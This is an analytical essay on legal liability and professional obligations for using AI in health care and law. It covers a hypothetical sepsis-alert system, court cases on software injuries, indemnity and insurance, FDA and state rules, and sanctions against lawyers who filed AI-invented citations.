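No court appears to have applied these duties to a hospital's AI, so any application is by analogy. Michelle Mello describes a hypothetical case in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*. A hospital uses a system called VitalSign to detect early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every 15 minutes, VitalSign scans 60 items in each patient's electronic record, and it alerts the nurse if it estimates the risk at 25 per cent or more. Before VitalSign, nurses screened patients at the start of each shift by observing them and using a simpler calculator. Suppose VitalSign gives no alert and a patient dies of sepsis.

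The family's lawyer would probably start with the hospital's decision to buy VitalSign. Before a hospital lets a doctor treat patients, it checks the doctor's training and record, then checks again every couple of years. It could ask similar questions about VitalSign, such as which patients the developer trained it on, what errors other hospitals have found, and whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medical devices, has reviewed it. A judge might be unwilling to treat software like a job applicant, but the lawyer could raise the same questions under the hospital's duty to provide adequate equipment.

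The hospital could reply that investigating products is the regulator's job. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a case about defective jaw implants, a New Mexico court left open whether hospitals must investigate the implants their surgeons use, but worried that they would spend a lot to duplicate the FDA's work with far less data. That worry is weaker for AI. A prediction system can perform well in one hospital and badly in another because their patients and record-keeping differ, and each hospital already has the records that would show how the system performs there.

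The sepsis model supplied to hospitals by Epic, a large American electronic health records company, shows why local testing matters. Wong and colleagues tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. Their main measure was the probability that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who does not, which would be 0.5 by chance. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model flagged 18 per cent of stays and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic objected that the study left out the tuning that hospitals are supposed to do before using the model, but this is a poor defence for a hospital that did no tuning itself.

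A local test can be simple. If the developer advertises that VitalSign catches 80 per cent of sepsis cases, but it catches only 60 per cent in this hospital, a test on the records of 50 past sepsis patients would flag about 30 of them instead of the expected 40. If the advertised figure held here, fewer than one in a thousand such tests would give a result that low. A small hospital with ten suitable records might see six flags instead of eight. Chance alone would produce a result that low or lower about one time in eight, so the small hospital would learn very little. It would need to pool records with other hospitals, and a court should probably expect less of it.

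Training falls under the duty to adopt and enforce policies. Nurses who use VitalSign need to know that no alert means a risk below 25 per cent, so a patient without an alert could still have a 20 per cent risk. They also need to know whether the old start-of-shift check continues. If the hospital dropped that check to save time, nobody was looking for the cases VitalSign missed, and the hospital, not the nurse, made that decision.

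Monitoring is harder to fit into the doctrine because the patient has to prove what the hospital knew. This gives a hospital a reason not to measure VitalSign's errors, since the results would be evidence against it and without them it can truthfully say it was unaware. The rule that a hospital is also responsible for what it *should* have known is meant to prevent this, but the patient then needs an expert to say what a reasonable hospital would have measured, and there is little established practice to cite. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Mello advises hospitals to monitor the riskiest systems most closely and to record which version of a model they are running. Without that record, neither side may be able to reconstruct what the system did at the time of the injury.

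Once a hospital knows that a system is failing, it has to act. In *Darling*, Schaefer wrote that the nurses should have told the doctor about the signs of danger and, if he did nothing, gone to the hospital authorities. Staff need a similar way to report problems with an AI system, including to someone who has the authority to switch it off. But switching it off can harm patients. If VitalSign catches 60 per cent of cases and the old screening caught 40, the hospital would do better to keep it, tell the nurses what it misses, and bring back the start-of-shift check.

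### Could a court treat the AI as staff?

Suppose the hospital did all of this properly, and VitalSign still missed a case that any competent nurse would have caught. A corporate negligence claim would fail because the hospital was careful. But if an excellent nurse had made the same mistake, the hospital would have been liable, since vicarious liability does not depend on the employer's own fault. Replacing the nurse's check with software has therefore reduced the hospital's liability as well as its wage bill.

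The best reason for treating the system as staff is that the hospital decides what it does, can turn it off and keeps the savings, much as with an employee. A court could ask whether the system's omission would have been negligent if a nurse had been responsible for it, without deciding whether software can truly be careless.

Vicarious liability is hard to apply to AI because it transfers liability for a wrong committed by someone else, and the law does not recognise software as someone who can owe a duty or commit a wrong. Schweikart (2021) lists legal personhood for AI as one way the law might evolve. Personhood would allow the AI to be treated as the wrongdoer, although it would have no money of its own. Employers are also liable for employees because they can direct them, but a hospital may have little control over a system that the developer updates remotely. Comparing AI to a nurse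 is also awkward when it does work that no nurse could do, such as rereading every record on the ward four times an hour.

Apparent agency avoids the problem of control, because it depends on what the hospital led the patient to believe. A clinic that gives its chatbot a first name and lists it as part of the "care team" has little ground to object if patients believe it. But there would still have to be a wrong to attribute to the clinic. An American court that wanted to help the patient would more likely extend corporate negligence or product liability, since both already cover faulty equipment. Still, the difference between a hospital's liability for a nurse and its liability for software is real, and it will grow as hospitals give AI more of the work that employees now do.

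### What courts have done with software injuries

Because so few decisions concern AI, Mello and her Stanford colleague Neel Guha looked at software in general. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reports a review of 803 court cases and a closer study of 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software. Some of the 51 arose outside health care, so they are not a count of AI malpractice cases. They also omit claims that settled before a judge issued a decision, as most claims do.

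The medical decisions fell into three groups. In one, software for managing care or resources was at fault. The patient in *Lowe v. Cerner* alleged that the design of a drug-ordering screen led doctors to believe they had scheduled a medicine when they had not, and the court upheld the claim. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, the plaintiffs alleged that the hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. They could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice because the software had an administrative function. That could help plaintiffs in states that require an affidavit of merit for malpractice claims.

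Another group of cases involved doctors or technicians who consulted software to make care decisions. The rest concerned software inside devices such as surgical robots, implants and pumps. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, someone made a mistake while reprogramming an infusion pump, and the patient received a fatal dose of morphine.

Plaintiffs did badly when they could show only that the software had produced an error. Courts wanted to know how and why the error happened, which is expensive to establish for ordinary software and may be impossible for a large AI model. According to Stanford HAI, Mello pointed out that a poor system nobody can explain may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one whose workings are clear, because lawyers cannot prove that the poor one caused the harm. Mello and Guha also found that courts did not distinguish AI from older software, so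 a ruling about a drug-ordering screen could also apply to a diagnostic model.

One of the 51 decisions comes up in nearly every discussion of medical AI. In August 2015 Joshua Sampson, 29, visited a heart-screening clinic in Albertville, Alabama, to find out whether he had inherited the congenital heart defect that had recently killed his father. The clinic, owned by two family doctors, performed tests under licence from a company called HeartWise. Clinic staff sent the measurements to Texas, where HeartWise employees entered them into its software, which produced a report marking each result "normal" or "abnormal". Sampson's heart ultrasound came back normal. His mother said that a nurse practitioner went through the report with him and told him in substance that he was healthy. Sampson died 17 days later from a congenital condition that thickens the heart muscle.

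In the Alabama Supreme Court case *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (2023), the clinic allegedly failed by using a screening program on the wrong patient and then treating its report as a diagnosis. Commentators often present the case as one of doctors trusting a flawed program, but no expert testified that the software should have flagged a problem from the measurements it received. The cardiologist who testified for Sampson's widow said that HeartWise's program was meant for people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have used it on a man of 29. One of the clinic's owners testified that no one had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died.

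The court ended the negligence claim against HeartWise but let a fraud claim continue over the way its website advertised the program. It also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors. Mello and Guha attribute this to the allegation that the doctors should have scrutinised the software's output. But the court revived the claims on procedural grounds, because the clinic and the doctors had never asked the trial judge to dismiss them and the judge should not have done so. The decision in *Sampson* is therefore no guide to how carefully a doctor must check software output.

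### Who finally pays?

A judgment against a hospital decides who pays the patient first. Contracts and insurance then decide who bears the loss.

HeartWise's licence agreement left the clinic with "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", and the court relied on this when it held that diagnosis and referral were the doctors' job. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* cites the case and recommends contract terms as a possible defence for developers. The protection is limited, because the court also accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering data correctly and for the accuracy of its protocols. The widow lost on those points because she had neither alleged nor proved a failure in them.

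Some developers disclaim all liability. Mello told Stanford Medicine in 2024 that ChatGPT's terms of use ruled out using it for medical decisions and disclaimed responsibility for any injury. She added that courts have historically not let product makers escape liability for personal injury this way, although it is still uncertain whether AI software is a product. A disclaimer may work better against a hospital, which signed the contract and had lawyers to read it, than against a patient who has never seen it.

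Hospitals can protect themselves with an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover specified losses of the other, or with a hold-harmless clause, in which one party agrees not to make the other bear certain losses. Mello and Guha suggest that developers should pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals for poor deployment or misuse. They also advise hospitals to require developers to carry a minimum amount of insurance, since an indemnity from a bankrupt start-up is worthless. In early 2024 they thought hospitals were in a strong position to demand such terms because so many developers wanted their business and data. A small clinic that accepts standard terms online doesn't have that bargaining power.

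Suppose a court awards $2 million over the death in the VitalSign example. With no indemnity, the hospital or its insurer pays all of it. With a full indemnity for model errors, the developer reimburses the hospital. If the contract caps the indemnity at one year's fees of $150,000, the hospital still bears $1,850,000. But the hospital and developer will first argue about whether the failure was a model error. The developer will say that the hospital chose the 25 per cent alert level and never tuned the system, and the hospital will say that no alert level would have saved this patient. The dispute over Epic's model suggests how hard it can be to separate a model's errors from a hospital's choices in using it.

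A few developers accept the risk themselves. Digital Diagnostics, whose system screens for eye disease in people with diabetes, carries malpractice insurance and takes responsibility for injuries the system causes. Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, also has a policy that covers its system. A hospital can treat such promises as some evidence that the product is reliable, because they would be expensive for a company that expected many errors.

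Malpractice insurers have mostly kept covering doctors who use AI. The chief operating officer of The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics (*The new malpractice frontier*, 2025) that the company's policies had no AI exclusion and that it would still defend a doctor if AI had played a part in the claim. She knew of no documented American malpractice case centred on AI. Some other insurers were adding riders for practices that rely heavily on AI, often limiting cover to FDA-approved uses and excluding experimental ones. European insurers had begun to set lower limits or higher deductibles for unvalidated systems or systems that a hospital uses outside their approved purpose.

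Broader exclusions have appeared in other kinds of business insurance. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional errors. It removes cover for claims arising from anyone's actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These changes may have little effect on a hospital with a conventional malpractice policy, but an app company with only general business cover could be uninsured for its sole activity. An exclusion may reduce what a patient can collect, even though the company still owes the full amount.

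### Making the institution the main defendant

Doctors' organisations want hospitals and developers to carry more of the risk. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The association wants hospitals and insurers that require the use of a particular product to be held responsible for its errors, and AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. It argues that doctors cannot be the only safeguard when so much of an AI system's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

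Price and Cohen (2023), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, propose a more general rule called enterprise liability, which would make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries that occur within the hospital system. Patients would no longer have to work out whether the radiologist was an employee or whether the mistake lay in the purchase or the training. Hospitals would also have a reason to test and monitor their AI, which matters because its performance varies so much from place to place. If a developer withheld the information a hospital needs to do this, liability would shift to the developer.

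Others would go further. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue argues that makers and deployers should bear the cost of all physical injuries arising from the use of AI, whether or not anyone was at fault. Sundholm (2025) prefers common enterprise liability, which treats the companies behind a system as a single group so that the patient doesn't have to work out each company's role. Sundholm would combine this with reform of the FDA's rules.

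Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor AI systems, because the "black box" nature of many systems makes flaws hard to find. Price and Cohen's exception for withheld information partly addresses this concern, but it does not help a hospital when the developer has disclosed everything it knows and nobody can explain the model's errors. Even then, the hospital can count the sepsis cases its system missed, even if it does not know why the system missed them.

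Heavier liability could also discourage hospitals from using AI that helps patients, if the added liability applies only when they use AI. Suppose negligence injures 90 patients a year at a hospital. The hospital pays for 30 of them, and the insurers of its independent doctors pay for the other 60. An AI system would prevent half of these injuries. If the hospital is liable for all negligent injuries whether or not it uses AI, adopting the system cuts the number it pays for from 90 to 45. If it takes on the doctors' share only when it uses AI, adoption raises the number from 30 to 45, which gives the hospital a financial reason to refuse a system that would prevent 45 injuries. The system would have to prevent more than two-thirds of the injuries before adoption reduced the number the hospital pays for. Price and Cohen's proposal is the first kind of rule. The American Medical Association's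 plan for required AI products is closer to the second, at least for hospitals that make their use compulsory.

Logue's no-fault version avoids disputes about negligence but creates disputes about causation. Many patients with sepsis die even when everyone acts promptly, so someone would have to decide which deaths "arise out of" a missing alert. If they read that phrase too broadly, hospitals would be insuring their patients against sepsis itself.

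Enterprise liability would also lead hospitals to seek more control over doctors' decisions, including when a doctor may overrule the AI, because the hospital would pay for every negligent decision. Some of that control may be illegal in states with a strict corporate practice doctrine.

If hospitals became the usual defendants, individual doctors would also have less at stake. Licensing boards could still discipline a doctor who accepted AI advice without reading it, but the "corporate shield" would keep more settlements out of the National Practitioner Data Bank, and the next hospital to hire that doctor might find no record there.

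## What do health regulators and professional bodies require of those who use AI?

Since 2024, American medical boards have had a shared statement of what they expect from doctors who use AI. Hospitals and clinics face federal rules, state laws and accreditation guidance, some of it voluntary.

### What the boards expect of doctors

In April 2024, delegates of the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. The statement is not binding, but JD Supra notes that the federation represents 71 boards with power over doctors' licences, and that people from nine boards sat on the committee that produced it. Sara Gerke, who wrote the 2019 chemotherapy analysis with two others, also sat on the committee.

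Boards regulate doctors rather than tools, so the statement makes the doctor "ultimately responsible" for using AI and accountable for any harm. Boards should scrutinize a doctor's conduct more closely as the tool's work gets closer to practising medicine.

A doctor who follows an AI recommendation must be able to give a clinical reason, even if the patient recovers. A doctor who departs from it should write down why. Either way, the record must include the output. If nobody can trace how the system reached its answer, the doctor must still offer a reasonable interpretation of that answer and explain why following or rejecting it met the standard of care. FSMB also expects doctors to know how the developer designed and trained the system, to get the patient's consent before using it, and to correct any notes it writes. Poor record-keeping was the basis for 6 per cent of board discipline between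 2015 and 2019.

Some of this is hard to apply. Under the statement, a doctor should generally reject AI advice only because following it would fall below the standard of care. But two treatments can both meet that standard, and the patient may prefer the one the AI did not recommend. Documentation also takes time. If a hospital doctor receives 60 AI suggestions in a shift, recording a reason for each at 30 seconds apiece would take half an hour. Because the statement is most explicit about documenting disagreement, a tired doctor has a small extra reason to agree with the AI.

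The statement also assumes that a doctor is using the tool. In May 2026 the federation created a group to draft recommendations or model guidelines for boards, especially on AI that does clinical work with little or no direct supervision by a doctor. FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) mentions companies "testing the boundaries" of AI in diagnosis and prescribing.

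### Other professional bodies

The American Psychological Association published ethical guidance on AI for psychologists in health care in 2025. Under this guidance, psychologists should tell clients about their use of AI and obtain consent, protect clients' data, check output for errors and bias, and keep using their own judgement. The guidance is advisory, but many state psychology boards enforce the association's ethics code, which already includes duties of competence and informed consent.

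Britain's General Medical Council relies mainly on its general standards, *Good medical practice*, under which doctors remain responsible for decisions they make with AI. Doctors who breach the standards seriously or persistently can lose the right to practise. The standards also require doctors to act when inadequate equipment or systems put patients at risk, so a doctor who notices that a hospital's AI keeps missing cases must do more than work around it.

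The American Medical Association (AMA) has no power over licences. In June 2026 its delegates adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool under doctors' oversight, and the AMA plans to work on standards for showing doctors the evidence behind a recommendation. The AMA disagrees with the boards about responsibility. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's liability framework divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems, and targets the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts.

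A profession that insists on making the final decision will find it awkward to argue that someone else should pay when that decision is wrong. The AMA's best answer is a case Bettelheim describes, in which an AI system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The doctor cannot verify what information the system used, and having the final say is worth little if the doctor cannot see that something is missing.

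### What hospitals have to do

The most detailed guidance for hospitals comes from the Joint Commission, a private body whose accreditation hospitals can use to qualify for Medicare payments. In June 2025 it announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians, to spread good practice to more than 80 per cent of American healthcare organisations (Joint Commission, 2025). The two organisations published their guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, in September.

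*Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* (Becker's Hospital Review) lists seven elements, including a governance structure, privacy, data security, continuing quality monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety problems. The guidance also covers bias assessment and staff training. A hospital that applied it to VitalSign, the hypothetical sepsis system from the previous section, would put someone in charge of the system, keep checking how many cases it missed, and report serious misses so that other hospitals could learn from them.

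Fenwick's *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* describes the guidance as voluntary and non-binding. The Joint Commission has since launched a certification for hospitals that use AI responsibly, according to 24x7, but that is also voluntary.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes most hospitals and many doctors' practices. A 2024 rule applies it to "patient care decision support tools", which range from AI systems to paper flowcharts. Hospitals and practices must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The Department of Health and Human Services can investigate and ultimately cut off funding. The American Medical Association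 opposed the proposed rule because of the liability it would create for doctors.

The duty to search for risky tools depends on a tool's inputs, so it can miss some tools that discriminate. A system that estimates patients' needs from past spending can underestimate the needs of a group on whom the health system has spent little, even if race is not in its data. The rule's general ban on discrimination still applies to such a system, but a hospital that only checks lists of inputs will not find it. A system that is equally inaccurate for everyone does not breach the rule.

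### When is software a medical device?

The FDA reviews many medical devices before they reach patients, but not all medical software is a device. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition. The agency explains how it reads the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version only three weeks old. The guidance is non-binding, but the statute behind it is law. Software escapes device regulation under this exclusion only if it meets four conditions:

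- it does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or published research;
- it supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- it enables that professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

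The brain-bleed detectors in the radiology experiments are medical devices because they analyse scans. A system that suggests a chemotherapy dose might not be one if it shows the doctor the patient's data and the research supporting that dose. Until 2026, the FDA held that such software had to offer a list of options to fall outside the device rules. According to Hooper Lundy, the agency will now not enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Because this is an enforcement policy, the FDA could reverse it without going to Congress.

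VitalSign is harder to classify. It reads records, not images, but sepsis can kill within hours. The FDA says a professional may be unable to review a recommendation independently when the decision is time-critical, which would make VitalSign a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

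The exclusion also requires that a health professional receive the advice. The blood-thinner clinic's system may therefore qualify if it drafts a reply for a doctor, but it cannot if it sends the same words straight to the patient. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance does not cover decision support for patients and consumers.

The independent review condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a doctor who approves a recommendation in four seconds does not turn the software into a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) is named for the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement should have rejected it. The condition is also hard to apply to chatbots, because a language model can give a convincing explanation that does not reflect how it produced the answer. A doctor can still check the recommended dose against the cited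 research, but that takes time.

The FDA does not regulate some software because a doctor can check it, and the medical boards hold the doctor responsible for checking. It is possible that no regulator has tested this software. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) finds no national policy or governance structure for AI that falls outside the device rules. Bettelheim reports that the FDA is considering a new framework for AI-enabled devices. That framework would not cover software that is not classed as a device. Bettelheim also reports that AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI and to avoid monitoring duties that ignore a product's actual risk.

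### Telling patients and checking the output

Several states have passed laws about AI in ordinary clinical care, separate from their statutes on AI therapy. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical matters. Each message must state that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.

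Texas Senate Bill 1188 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including recommending treatment, to tell patients and to review the records the AI creates, according to AMA's *State Legislative Activity* (2025). Another Texas law, House Bill 149, requires disclosure whenever a licensed person provides health care or treatment that involves an AI system. In Utah, doctors and other licensed professionals must prominently disclose their use of generative AI at the start of a "high-risk" interaction, such as one in which the AI collects health information and gives personal medical advice.

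Suppose the blood-thinner clinic is in California. If a doctor approved the message telling the patient to stop her medicine, the clinic doesn't have to tell her that AI wrote it. If no doctor read it, the clinic must add the notice and the contact details. The notice might prompt her to call someone, but it doesn't make the advice safer, and the clinic has still complied with the disclosure law. The exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone read messages but doesn't specify how carefully. Approving thirty messages in two minutes might qualify, although a board could still treat that as neglect.

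### How voluntary guidance becomes evidence

Non-binding guidance can still determine the outcome of a malpractice case, because the patient needs an expert to testify about what competent care required. An expert who can cite the medical boards' statement sounds less like someone paid to give a personal opinion. Federal evidence rules, which many states have copied, let an expert rely on a publication and read from it to the jury once a witness has established that it is a reliable authority.

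Suppose a radiologist dismisses a correct AI warning about a brain bleed without recording why, and the patient sues. The patient's expert cites the 2024 statement, under which a doctor should document such a disagreement. The radiologist's expert replies that hardly any doctors do. That argument may succeed in a state that defines competent care by custom, but where courts follow the new Restatement, the jury can decide that competent radiologists would expect a note even if most don't write one.

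The patient still has to prove causation, and the missing note did not cause the bleeding. Under the guidance, the missing note would hurt the radiologist more as evidence that there was no good reason to record. Guidance on monitoring is more directly linked to injury. If a hospital never measured how many sepsis cases VitalSign missed, an expert could argue that the monitoring described in the Joint Commission's guidance would have exposed the problem before the sepsis patient died.

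*Darling*, the case of the football player's leg, helps patients make that argument because the jury could consider accreditation standards. The hospital's lawyer would point out that the Joint Commission's AI guidance is not an accreditation standard, but it is still evidence of what hospitals could reasonably have done after September 2025. A hospital that earned the new certification and then stopped monitoring would be in a worse position, because it had publicly committed to monitoring.

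Guidance can become binding if a board writes it into its rules, a legislature copies it into a statute, or an insurer makes it a condition of cover.

### Duties for the doctor, choices for the hospital

| Instrument | Date | Who must comply | Main requirement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical boards' statement | 2024 | Nobody directly; addressed mainly to doctors | Justify and record the use of AI; inform patients | None of its own; boards can discipline under existing law |
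| American Psychological Association guidance | 2025 | Nobody directly; addressed to psychologists | Obtain consent; check output | None of its own; boards can enforce related ethics rules |
| General Medical Council standards | 2024 | UK doctors | Take responsibility for decisions; act on unsafe systems | Limits on practice or loss of registration |
| AMA policies | 2026 | Nobody | Keep AI under doctors' oversight | None |
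| Joint Commission guidance | 2025 | Nobody; hospitals can adopt it | Govern, monitor and report on AI | None |
| Federal anti-discrimination rule | 2024 | Hospitals and practices with federal funding | Find tools that use protected traits; reduce the risk | Investigation; possible loss of funding |
| FDA decision support guidance | 2026 | Nobody directly; device law binds mainly developers | Follow device rules unless the software is excluded | FDA enforcement under device law |
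| California AB 3030 | In force 2025 | Facilities, clinics and doctors' offices | Label AI messages, or have a licensed provider review them | Action against the facility's or doctor's licence |
| Texas SB 1188 | 2025 | Health practitioners | Disclose AI; review the records it creates | Civil penalties, from $5,000 for a negligent violation |

The binding duties on hospitals in the table concern discrimination and notices to patients. None of these instruments requires a hospital to show that an AI system works on the hospital's own patients. The Joint Commission's guidance comes closest, but it is voluntary. Institutions have more obligations in England, where the law requires most of the health service's steps for adopting an AI system.

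American doctors often have little control over the systems they answer for. The hospital buys a system like VitalSign and sets its alert level, which a doctor on the ward may not know, let alone be able to change. Yet Payne (2024) notes in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* that the federation leaves responsibility with doctors even if the hospital or another employer supplied the AI.

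One argument for keeping the doctor responsible is that the doctor can examine the patient and notice when the software's answer makes no sense. Another is that if a hospital, a developer and a purchasing committee share the duty, nobody may perform it. But the hospital can measure how often a system is wrong, which a doctor treating one patient cannot do.

The boards partly recognise this in their statement, which says that hospitals and insurers that select AI tools "should" train doctors, give them access to performance reports and regularly review whether the tools work. If a hospital provides no such reports, a board can take that into account when it judges the doctor, but it cannot discipline the hospital.

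## What do lawyers and law firms owe when they use AI?

Lawyers' ethics rules cover people higher up in an organisation than a medical board can discipline. In most American states only lawyers can own a law firm, so the people who run the firm are licensed too, and the authorities can discipline them for running it badly.

In July 2024 the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA), the country's largest lawyers' organisation, explained in Formal Opinion 512 how those rules apply to generative AI. The opinion interprets the ABA's Model Rules of Professional Conduct but is not binding by itself. The states have adopted the Model Rules in varying forms and enforce their own versions.

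### The duties in Opinion 512

The committee believes that a competent lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and cannot do and has to check its output, but does not have to be an AI expert. How much checking is enough depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer using AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not have to reread them all if an earlier test on a smaller set showed that the summaries were accurate.

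Checking only a sample of the citations in a court brief does not work, because a single invented case can do serious damage. If one citation out of 27 is false, a lawyer who checks three at random will find it only one time in nine. Paying for a specialist research tool does not help much either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which leading legal tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. Those tools date from 2024 and newer ones are probably better, but lawyers still cannot tell which answers are wrong without looking them up.

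The duty of confidentiality covers nearly everything a lawyer learns while representing a client. Some AI tools learn from what users type, so one client's information could appear in an answer to someone else, perhaps a colleague at the same firm who represents a competitor. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering such information into one of these tools. The committee does not accept a standard sentence in the engagement letter as consent.

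Lawyers must also bill honestly. Suppose a motion used to take ten hours at $400 an hour. With AI, the lawyer spends 15 minutes writing instructions and two hours checking the draft, so the bill should fall from $4,000 to $900. A lawyer who charges a flat $4,000 may have to lower that too, because the committee thinks an unchanged flat fee for much less work can be unreasonable. Flat fees also give the firm a reason to skimp on checking, because time spent checking reduces its profit, whereas a client billed by the hour would pay for that time.

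Lawyers also owe candour to the court. They must not knowingly make a false statement of law, and they must correct any they discover they have made. The ban on knowing falsehoods does not cover a lawyer who never looked up a false citation, because that lawyer did not know it was false. In federal court, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure fills most of that gap. A lawyer who signs a brief certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law.

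The rules on supervision matter most for firms. Model Rule 5.1 requires partners and other managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures to keep its lawyers within the rules. Rule 5.3 extends the duty to the work of nonlawyers, such as paralegals and outside contractors. In 2012 the ABA changed the title of Rule 5.3 from nonlawyer "assistants" to nonlawyer "assistance", a word that fits software fairly well. For AI, the committee expects managers to set a clear policy on permitted uses and to train their staff. Supervisors then have to make reasonable efforts to see that people follow the policy.

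A manager does not automatically breach the duty to supervise when an associate cites an invented case in a filing, but can breach it even if no client is harmed. The Model Rules impose this duty on individual lawyers, while New York and New Jersey also impose it on firms.

State ethics bodies have mostly elaborated on these duties. In early 2025, the Texas ethics committee published Opinion 705 and the Oregon State Bar published Formal Opinion 2025-205, which are broadly similar. Courts have set more concrete requirements. UNC Law Library mentions a 2026 change to Florida's court rules that requires filings to include a statement verifying that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". This adds little work for a careful lawyer, but a lawyer who makes the statement without checking has knowingly said something false, which makes ignorance a much weaker excuse.

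### How judges came to examine the firm

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief in an airline passenger's injury claim that cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith. Damien Charlotin's public database of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records a $5,000 penalty, to be paid jointly by the two lawyers and their firm. They also had to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

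In the earliest case, a firm shared the penalty with its lawyers. Under Rule 11, a court must hold a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. In later cases, judges have looked more closely at what the firm itself did.

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), an insurance case in the US District Court for the Central District of California, a lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to write an outline for a ten-page brief and sent it to K&L Gates, a firm on the same side. Lawyers at K&L Gates worked the outline into the brief without knowing or asking where the research came from. Nobody at either firm checked the research. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Checking three citations at random would have had a 72 per cent chance of finding an error.

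Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed to handle the dispute, could not verify two of the citations and emailed the lawyers. K&L Gates removed those two and resubmitted the brief with about half a dozen AI errors still in it. Wilner threw out the plaintiff's briefs, denied her request for documents, and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. He penalised no individual lawyer because he saw the affair as "a collective debacle". He did not discuss in his order whether either firm had an AI policy. He wrote that no reasonably competent attorney should "out-source research and writing to this technology". That standard is stricter than Opinion 512 and already sounds dated, but his criticism of the failure to verify has held up better.

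In July 2025 a judge examined a firm's policy, and it helped the firm avoid punishment. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner sued Alabama's former prisons commissioner. Butler Snow, the firm defending the commissioner, filed two routine motions with five false citations between them. Judge Anna Manasco's *Sanctions Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 2025) traced how they got there. One lawyer drafted the motions, and a partner added citations from ChatGPT without looking them up. The drafter proofread the additions for grammar and typing errors but did not check the law, because he did not normally check citations from his superiors. The head of the practice group, whose name was on both motions, skimmed one and did not review the other.

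Butler Snow had warned its lawyers about this risk in June 2023. Its policy required them to get written permission before using AI tools for research and to check the results in full. After the false citations came to light, it paid another firm to verify more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings, which found no other fabricated citations.

Manasco thought modest fines were failing to deter lawyers, especially when the client learned of the misconduct and kept the lawyer anyway. She publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that she also ordered them to disclose her ruling. She released the firm, finding that it had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations*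 (2025) notes, however, that she cited the firm's warnings and policies as a reason why a fine and reprimand were not enough for the lawyers.

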